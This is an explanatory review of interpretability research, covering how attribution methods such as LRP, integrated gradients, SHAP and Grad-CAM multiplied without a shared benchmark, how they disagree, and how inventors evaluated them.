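# Method proliferation without shared benchmarks in interpretability research

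## What is an interpretability method, and what would a shared benchmark do for it?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. Many researchers call the same work explainable AI, or XAI. It is needed because no person writes the rules that a neural network follows. Engineers choose a structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well on its training examples. Reading those numbers does not reveal the rules. The front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, states that nobody really knows how large language models work inside.

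People want explanations for different reasons. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what their goals were in a recent project that used an explanation method. Respondents could name more than one goal; 58.8% named understanding patterns in the data, 58.8% increasing trust, 52.9% debugging the model, and only 8.8% complying with regulations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, have more ambitious goals. They want closer monitoring and control of AI systems, and also new scientific knowledge, since a network that outperforms human-designed tools in a field presumably represents something that scientists in that field don't yet know. These goals have different requirements, since an explanation must be correct about the model to be useful for debugging but can increase trust merely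 by looking right.

### Explaining one answer, and explaining a mechanism

Much of the research from about 2013 onward produced attribution methods, which score each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) for its influence on the model's output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

Such a map can reveal a difference between two accurate classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two that both scored very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the model's output score among the pixels. In a photograph of a horse, the bright pixels for one classifier, a neural network, lay on the horse and its rider. For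 the other, an older design that summarises hand-designed image measurements as "Fisher vectors", they lay in the bottom left corner, on a small text tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag.

The researchers then edited some images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Accuracy on the test photographs could not have revealed this reliance on the tag, because those photographs had tags too. The researchers needed the edited images to confirm the reliance, which the heatmap had only suggested.

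A saliency map covers one input at a time. Sharkey and colleagues sort the field by the question researchers ask: users of attribution methods want to know why a model made a particular decision, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know how it solves a whole class of problems. These researchers try to explain a model's behaviour through its internal components and representations, by breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. One example in the review is a small network trained on modular addition, in which totals wrap round as on a clock face. Researchers who analysed it found that it had learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, unlike the way people are taught to add. Attribution scores for the two input numbers would have shown only that both mattered.

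A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations (the numbers passing between its layers) as a few active units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one concept.

There are many methods of both kinds. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Their categories overlapped: 18% of the papers concerned attribution, 19% mechanistic interpretability, and 31% explanations in terms of concepts, a group that includes SAEs. Of all the papers, 77% proposed a new method. These figures are approximate, since the team checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of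 them, but errors at that rate could not account for a share as large as 77%. Anyone who wants to explain a model therefore needs some way to tell which methods are good.

### What ImageNet did for image classification

Other parts of machine learning have a standard procedure for this. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had funded ambitious AI research for years but had trouble judging whether it was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency began to set narrow, concrete problems, publish data for them, and score all contestants on data they had not seen.

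A benchmark in this style has a task, a fixed dataset split into training and test sets, an agreed score, and a public ranking. Orr and Kang (2024) use a definition that also requires a community of researchers to adopt the data and the score as its common framework for comparing methods. By that definition, a test that only its inventors run is not a shared benchmark, however well they designed it.

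The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, met every condition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was run. Contestants had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. According to *Eval Factsheets* (2025), there were 1.2 million images for development, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, and the organisers kept the test labels on their own server. Contestants sent in their answers and learned their scores at the end. Each photograph had only one official label but might show several objects, such as a strawberry next to an apple, so contestants could give five labels per image, and their answer counted as correct if any of the five matched. The "top-5 error" is the share of test images for which none did.

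The organisers also tried two other scores. One allowed only a single label per image, and the other gave a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a ship. All three scores ranked the contestants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error. If the rankings had differed, the contest would have been much weaker evidence of which entries were better.

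The table gives the winning results, from Russakovsky and colleagues up to 2014 and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) after that.

| Year | Winning entry | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | deep neural network | 11.7% |
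| 2014 | GoogLeNet | deep neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | deep neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | deep neural network | 2.25% |

The important row is 2012, when the only deep network entered beat the runner-up by almost ten percentage points. The runner-up used Fisher vectors and had an error of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three pioneers of deep networks, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before the 2012 contest. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in the interview collection *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), mentions a stigma around deep learning and credits the change of mind to striking results on a benchmark that the community broadly understood.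 By 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all did, although Fisher vector methods still gave respectable results.

Researchers could adopt deep networks without settling why they worked. Good benchmark scores were enough, provided that they meant something outside the benchmark. Researchers later tested whether they did, and Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence. When one group rebuilt the ImageNet test set, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held. Another group found that the ranking of 16 ImageNet models carried over almost perfectly to other image-classification tasks. So model rankings generalize well even though absolute scores don't, and the ranking is what a field needs to drop its weaker methods.

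ImageNet also had drawbacks as a benchmark. *BioBench* (2025), which tests vision models on scientific images, compared 46 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.55 between their scores on its tasks and on ImageNet, falling to 0.42 among the models that did best on ImageNet. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a complaint by Koch and Peterson that benchmark contests push researchers towards small improvements on whatever is already winning, at the expense of other lines of work. This is a serious criticism of computer vision after 2014, but it applies less to interpretability, where three papers in four introduce something new.

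### Why explanations have no answer key

An ImageNet-style benchmark for interpretability would run every attribution method on the same photographs, score the resulting maps and publish a ranking. It would have to fix the models as well as the tasks, data and scoring rules, because rival explanations are comparable only if they explain the same model. That is an easy change from ImageNet, where contestants brought their own models. Scoring the explanations is harder. A person can label a photograph by looking at it, and a classifier's answer is right or wrong according to that label. An explanation would have to be checked against a label stating why the model gave its answer, and nobody has such labels.

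People could outline the horse in each photograph and score each map by how well it matched the outline. This would have ranked the map that exposed the source tag near the bottom, even though that map was correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from the features that influence the model's prediction. Scoring by outline treats the two as the same, but an explanation of a model has to match the second. In interpretability, ground truth therefore means the known correct explanation of what the model does, whether or not the model is right.

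More careful annotators would not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, anyone who understood the model well enough to write the correct explanation would not need an interpretation method. People can judge an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing they find it, but not its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they object to researchers who measure one property and report it as the other.

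An experiment on Grad-CAM, one of the most popular attribution methods for image classifiers, shows how much the two can differ. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the bottom of its input. They fixed at zero the connections that would have carried information from the lowest 54 of 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. It still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy, against 90.4% for the same network with those connections intact. They then prepared 200 pictures, each with one animal in the usable area and another of the same kind in the blocked area, and ran Grad-CAM and seven related methods on them.

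Grad-CAM also highlighted the dead strip. The magnitude of its scores there averaged about 22% of the magnitude for the whole map, and for EigenCAM, a related method, the figure passed 50%. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each of the network's internal feature maps a single weight for the whole image, so a pattern that matters at the top also lights up at the bottom, where the later layers ignore it. Such a heatmap would look plausible to a person because it marks an animal at the bottom of the picture, but it is false for that part of the image. The map of the source tag, by contrast, looked odd but was faithful.

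Only one of the eight methods, HiResCAM, highlighted nothing in the dead strip. But its maps were blank over 61% of the image, well beyond the strip, and an entirely blank map would also have passed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues knew only which pixels their network could not use, so they could show that a method was wrong to highlight those pixels, but not that the rest of its map was right.

The main way around the missing labels is their approach of building a model or a dataset so that part of the answer is known in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which calls ground truth on real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined", uses artificial images of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on cluttered backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background has no bearing on the class, so a map that highlights it is wrong. However, a method that does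 well on these images may not do well on the networks people care about. For ImageNet, researchers answered the equivalent doubt by re-running the contest on other labelled photographs, but interpretability researchers have no other labels to use.

The alternative is a proxy metric, a computable score that stands in for the quality of an explanation when there is no ground truth. One common kind deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a further disagreement over which facts about a model an explanation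 must match.

Some researchers regard all this as growing pains. They can point out that deep learning also relied on improvised methods long before it had a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject this argument because deep learning had benchmarks on which anyone could see the improvement, while research on explanation has no clear signal of progress. The history of ImageNet supports them, since doubters changed their minds in 2012 because of a benchmark score. Srinivas, a co-author, gives a personal account of the same paper in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026). He names ImageNet as the model to follow and hopes for a challenge on which progress would count as progress in interpretability itself. He also says he is unsure whether the field has made any meaningful progress so far.

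Comparison is hard because the answer key is missing, but researchers could have run their methods side by side on the same models at any time, using whatever imperfect scores they had. Why did they so rarely do it? When benchmarks for attribution did arrive, did they change which methods survived? And is mechanistic interpretability, with its own fast-growing stock of methods, now following the same pattern?

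## How did one idea become hundreds of attribution methods?

Nearly every attribution method starts from the idea that a feature matters to a model's output if changing the feature would change the output. A researcher still has to decide how big the change should be, what to put in place of the original value, and how to divide the credit when two features matter only in combination. Most methods published since 2013 differ in decisions like these.

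### From the gradient to SHAP

Two papers from the end of 2013 changed the input in very different ways. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered whole regions of a photograph to test whether an image classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's answer became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball. Researchers now call this method occlusion. If f(x) is the model's score for an input x, the occlusion score of a region is f(x) minus the model's score with that region covered.

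Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, considered tiny changes to the pixels instead. They began with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights show how much each pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient, the list of rates ∂f/∂xᵢ at which the score changes as each pixel xᵢ changes. Their saliency map shows the size of each rate. One backward pass through the network, as in training, produces the whole map, whereas occlusion requires a fresh run for every position of the square.

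Zeiler and Fergus had also described a "deconvnet", which projects activity inside the network back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues proved that this is almost the same computation as the gradient. The only difference is at the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The gradient computation blocks the returning signal wherever the unit's original input was negative, whereas the deconvnet blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative. A year later, in *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) blocked it in both cases, which produced a third method, guided backpropagation. They wanted a new method because the deconvnet relies on positions recorded in a network's pooling layers, and they had just built a network without pooling layers. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional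 Neural Networks* (2016) treats the rule for passing the signal back as the main difference among all methods of this group.

A gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. If a loan model adds two points for every year of employment, the gradient is 2 both for an applicant with no years and for one with thirty, although employment adds 0 points for the first and 60 for the second. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that exposed the source tag in the horse photographs. LRP is designed to give each pixel a share of the output score, called its relevance, so that the shares add up to the output. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats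 this down to the pixels. Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, for a total of 3. The inputs receive 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2, which still add up to 6.

This arithmetic becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, because the divisor is then close to zero. One variant of the rule adds a small constant to the divisor, another weights positive and negative contributions differently, and some researchers use different rules in different layers. Bach and colleagues originally defined LRP as a set of constraints, chiefly that the total must stay the same from layer to layer, and noted that algorithms that give different results could satisfy them.

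All the methods so far except occlusion need access to the model's internals, and some models, such as decision trees, have no usable gradient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for any classifier, intended for people who must decide whether to act on a prediction or deploy a model. LIME switches the input's features on and off at random, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to variants close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

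An earlier method, CAM, worked only on image networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. *Grad-CAM* (October 2016) uses gradients to extend the idea to many more designs. An image network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps (A₁, A₂, ...), each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aₖ a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over that map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry patch over the relevant region, whereas earlier methods produced a scatter of pixels.

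Gradients have a further weakness: they vanish where the model has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient map would present x as nearly irrelevant. Two methods from 2017 avoid the problem by comparing the input with a reference input x′, such as a black image. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from the reference input back through the network, much as LRP passes relevance. Integrated gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one and multiplies it by the distance the feature has travelled:

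IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and in the example x receives the full 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed conditions that any method should meet. One is that if the input and the reference input differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Another is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recount in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that many existing methods failed these conditions.

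Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017 as an attempt to unify existing methods. LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT all present an output as a sum with one term per feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that, given a rule for what the model outputs when some features are absent, only one way of choosing the terms meets three conditions they thought desirable. Each term must be the feature's Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 formula for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The exact computation needs 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, about a million for twenty, so most software approximates it. KernelSHAP, for example, is LIME with its weighting of the variants replaced by one that yields Shapley values.

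Smilkov and colleagues developed SmoothGrad, also from 2017, largely to make gradient maps look cleaner. Gradient maps of photographs look speckled, so SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Leavitt and Morcos noticed a cycle in which some researchers designed a new method to fix a flaw in existing ones, and others then found significant flaws in the new method. They regard this as science working as it should, through iteration and replication, which would be right if later methods had kept the earlier fixes. Often they did not. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its scores still measure sensitivity and do not add up to the output, a problem LRP had addressed two years earlier. Grad-CAM's scores do not add up to the output either. A user in 2018 could not assume that the newest method included the improvements of older ones.

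### A method is a bundle of choices

Sarpong and Commey reduce the whole family to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between the reference and the actual input, how to perturb the input, and what quantity to conserve while passing scores back through the network. Changing one choice is enough to produce a new method with its own name, as the examples below show. Most of these examples come from their survey.

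| Starting point | What changes | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | multiply by the input | Input times gradient |
| Gradient | average over noisy copies of the input | SmoothGrad |
| Gradient | take the variance over noisy copies | VarGrad |
| Integrated gradients | average over many reference inputs drawn from the data | Expected gradients |
| Integrated gradients | bend the path around regions where the gradient is flat | Guided integrated gradients |
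| Integrated gradients | follow a path from a blurred image to the sharp one | Blur integrated gradients |
| Integrated gradients | add up the scores within image regions | XRAI |
| Occlusion | use thousands of random masks | RISE |
| Occlusion | average over likely contents of the covered region | Prediction difference analysis |
| Grad-CAM | skip the averaging of gradients over each map | HiResCAM |
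| Grad-CAM | weight each map by the effect of deleting it | Ablation-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | weight the maps by their principal components | EigenCAM |

New methods kept appearing after SHAP because its uniqueness proof does not settle what it means for a feature to be "absent". One option is to replace an absent feature with values from other cases, regardless of the features that remain. For a loan model, this may create a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment, and the model's output is unreliable because its training data included no such person. The other option is to draw only values that fit the remaining features, but then a feature the model doesn't use can get a nonzero score because it is correlated with one the model does use. Researchers have defended both options, and the results agree only if the features are independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sundararajan and Najmi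 found at least four different quantities called Shapley values in model explanation, and these disagreed even on simple examples.

The number of attribution methods depends on what counts as a separate one. Sarpong and Commey write of "dozens", and 56 of the 105 works they analyse introduce a method, but they chose those works for their mathematics and were not trying to count every method in the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of papers from three conferences suggests a larger number. If its attribution papers proposed new methods as often as the sample as a whole, those conferences added about 85 in 2023 and 2024 alone. Hundreds is therefore a reasonable estimate for the whole period, provided that variants count as separate methods.

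Many of the named methods overlap in what they compute. In a network of ReLU units without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), LRP with its basic rule, the main version of DeepLIFT, and integrated gradients all give exactly the same scores as input times gradient, provided the last two use an all-zero reference input. Integrated gradients matches because the gradient in such a network stays the same along the line from zero to the input. Most networks have bias terms, and the equivalence fails there, but *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) cites evidence that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also behave very similarly in practice.

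Several researchers have tried to unify the methods. Covert and colleagues call methods that measure the effect of removing features "removal-based"; these include occlusion, RISE and SHAP. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws on a broader result by Han and colleagues, who showed that eight prominent methods all approximate the model near one input with a simpler model. The eight are occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME, a variant of LIME, the plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the approximation error.

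Zhang and colleagues also point out that the same techniques work on things other than input features. Shapley values can divide the credit for an output among training examples (Data Shapley) or a network's internal units (Neuron Shapley), and mechanistic interpretability researchers use both perturbations and gradients to score internal components. New attribution methods can therefore be created for training examples and internal components in the same ways as for input features.

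These schemes make the methods easier to compare, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to lead to practical advice. But users can't work out which settings to pick from a list of settings alone. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which method is correct usually has no answer until someone has said what the explanation is for.

### One function, seven explanations

A product of two numbers is enough to show the problem. At the point (2, 3), the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6, the area of a rectangle with sides 2 and 3. Nothing about how the function works is hidden.

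| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing a feature with 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing a feature with 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, reference input (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, reference input (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, reference input (3, 1) | −2 | 5 |

The gradient ranks x₁ first because slightly lengthening the side of length 2 adds area at a rate of 3, the length of the other side, while lengthening the side of length 3 adds area at a rate of 2. Multiplying each rate by the length of its own side gives both sides a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the area, because each side gets credit for the whole area even though the area depends on both sides.

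Integrated gradients scores each side of the rectangle by multiplying its change by the average length of the other side, as the rectangle changes from a reference input to (2, 3). From (0, 0), x₁ grows by 2 while x₂ averages 1.5, so x₁ receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. x₂ grows by 3 while x₁ averages 1, so it also receives 3. From (1, 1), x₁ grows by 1 while x₂ averages 2, so x₁ receives 2. x₂ grows by 2 while x₁ averages 1.5, so x₂ receives 3. These last two scores add up to 5, the difference between the final area of 6 and the starting area of 1, and their ranking is the reverse of the gradient's. From (3, 1), x₁ receives a negative score because the rectangle becomes narrower.

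The split of credit also depends on the path. If x₁ grows to its full length from (0, 0) before x₂ starts, the area stays at zero until x₂ grows, so x₂ gets all 6. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all 6. The straight line splits the credit evenly, and so does the Shapley value, which averages the two orders.

Each of these numbers is correct for the procedure that produced it. Studying the function more closely wouldn't help anyone choose between them, since it is already fully known. The choice depends on what the user wants to know, for instance whether a small change matters or whether the difference from some typical case does. A user who sees only a bar chart labelled "feature importance" can't tell which of these the bars show.

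### How much do the methods disagree in practice?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured this on real models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all considered the raw scores incomparable and judged agreement by the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

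The team turned these criteria into six measures. "Feature agreement" is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. "Rank agreement" counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Two more measures also require matching signs, and the last two compare the order of a chosen set of features. The team then ran LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on models for four datasets. COMPAS is a table with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit is a table with twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two datasets contain news sentences and photographs, respectively. The gradient-based methods do not work on tree models, so the team compared only LIME and KernelSHAP on those.

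Disagreement was common. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. On the news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Rank agreement is a harsh measure, though, because two lists that differ only by a shift of one place would score zero, and the plain gradient and input times gradient still shared 61% of their top words. On photographs, the result depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but this is weak evidence of general agreement because the two methods are closely related. The correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

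Krishna and colleagues also asked how people choose when methods disagree. They showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants saw some disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was one of the two options, and input times gradient 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, with some participants favouring newer papers. In another third, participants said the explanation fitted their intuition, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fitting intuition is plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against mistaking for faithfulness.

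The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. It is based on only the 14 people who reported encountering such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no way to decide. The other two suggested measuring the explanations' fidelity to the model. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but the larger set of interviews suggests that people who use these tools are familiar with the situation.

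### Should the methods agree at all?

Koenen and Wright object that most of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because some explanations are better than others. They trained a small network on 2,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, so they knew the true effect of every feature. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave X₂ a score of about 1 in every case, which is the correct rate of change. Input times gradient gave it a score close to its value, which averages 2 and is its correct contribution compared with zero. Integrated gradients, with the average case as the reference input, correctly gave it a score near zero whenever X₂ was close to its average. A feature can therefore rank first under one method and last under another even when both are correct.

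Krishna and colleagues' own results fit this objection well. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. The same split appeared for logistic regression, whose weights are easy to read and whose gradient is easy to compute exactly. When Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison, they found the same low agreement between rankings. But when they followed each feature separately across defendants, the scores from the contribution methods rose and fell together. Much of the conflict in the rankings came from the methods' different points of comparison.

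Krishna and colleagues suggested instead that methods disagree because complex models are harder to approximate, so each method goes wrong in its own way. In their tests, disagreement tended to be at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression. That fits their explanation, but interactions between features could also explain it. For a linear model, occlusion, input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same answer if each compares with zero. Once features interact, as they did for the rectangle, the methods give different answers even when every computation is exact.

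Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the two methods share the same settings. They recommend checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their reference inputs and their definitions of absence, then measuring the approximation error in each. They say researchers should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches. *GRANITE* (2026) also requires both explanations to concern the same behaviour of the model and the same kind of influence, but it counts as disagreement any differences in how features are removed or how credit for interactions is assigned. Even these more careful definitions would therefore give different counts of how often methods disagree.

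The objection is largely right about the measurements, but it does little to help the people interviewed. A loan applicant who asks why a bank turned them down has not picked a reference input, and the analyst who answers may not know that the software uses one. Two explanations can give the same bankruptcy opposite signs and both be correct, but the analyst has to know what each one compares the applicant with before telling the applicant anything.

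Attribution methods sometimes conflict because one of them is wrong, not because they measure different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted a strip of the image that their network could not use. Changing those pixels has no effect on the output, so a map that presents them as influential is wrong whether influence means the effect of a small change, a large change or a change from any reference input. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also limits what any of these methods can guarantee. Researchers need tests to separate such mistakes from differences in what the methods measure.

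*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with developers controlling how much the methods agree. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are true and treats them as one of several signals for checking a model. Methods can agree and all be wrong, and because the training produces a different model, it cannot show which method was right about the original.

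## How were new attribution methods evaluated when they were published?

Inventors are well placed to test a new method because they already have it running and can run rival methods alongside it. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed what inventors did in practice. They searched twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles with words such as "explain", "explanation" or "interpretable", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces left 494. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model, and 312 of those introduced a new one. Only 49 papers in seven years worked solely with existing methods, though their number rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020.

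The 312 papers cover explanation methods of every kind, so the percentages are not for attribution alone. But the three most common kinds of explanation all score or mark features: lists of feature scores, heatmaps, and maps that mark each feature as relevant or irrelevant. The search also missed some important papers, such as Sundararajan and colleagues' paper on integrated gradients, because its title, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", contains none of the search words.

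### Evidence from a few good examples

Of the 312 papers, 33% supported their method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few reasonable-looking explanations that may have been hand-picked. Some authors who measured nothing argued that their model was interpretable by design, and others relied on mathematical theory.

A good-looking example shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful, and readers can't tell how many worse examples the authors left out. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) tested how misleading such a selection can be. They ran five explanation methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME, on models that predict whether a certain protein binds to a stretch of DNA. They then measured how much the highest-scoring part of each sequence overlapped the real binding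 site, as recorded in a public database.

The results depended heavily on the protein. In one of the three models, the median overlap for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, was above one half for every method. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero on the vast majority of sequences. The team still found it easy to pick out successful examples. If a method finds the site in one sequence out of twenty, an author who looks at sixty sequences will have about three successful examples to publish.

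An explanation with low overlap may still be right about the model. SP1 binds in DNA that is rich in the letters G and C, so a model could predict binding from that background without locating the site. Whether the fault is in the explanation or the model, a reader shown only three successful pictures would not see it.

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed how genomics researchers use explanation methods. They collected 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mentioned interpretability, genomics and machine learning, and used a language model to extract the details from the full texts. A team member checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's answers. In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense, and only 2.81% ran laboratory experiments to check it. Most reported one to three successes,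 typically without disclosing whether they had examined other cases or seen any failures.

These researchers were mostly applying existing methods, so the figures don't describe how inventors evaluated new ones. The sample was also broad, because a paper could be included for mentioning an "attention mechanism", a common part of modern networks. Still, the figures show that users were not making the comparisons that inventors had left out.

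### What did the measurements measure?

In Nauta and colleagues' review, 58% of the papers included some quantitative test. The team sorted these tests by twelve properties that a good explanation might have. "Correctness" is their term for faithfulness, "coherence" is agreement with what people already believe, and "output-completeness" is whether the explanation covers enough to account for the model's output. Other properties include the explanation's size and its stability when the input changes slightly.

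Most papers with a quantitative test measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three papers, about two-fifths of those with such a test, measured exactly one, often coherence. Overall, coherence and output-completeness were measured most often, ahead of correctness. So a good part of the 58% are papers that measured plausibility.

The team's catalogue of tests lists about sixty papers that compared explanations with an expected answer, such as an outline of the object in a photograph. About thirty removed or added features in order of their scores and tracked the model's output. Only five scrambled the model's internal parameters to see whether the explanation changed, as it should if it depends on what the model has learned. The catalogue has 29 kinds of automated test in all, so even papers that reported measurements often measured different things.

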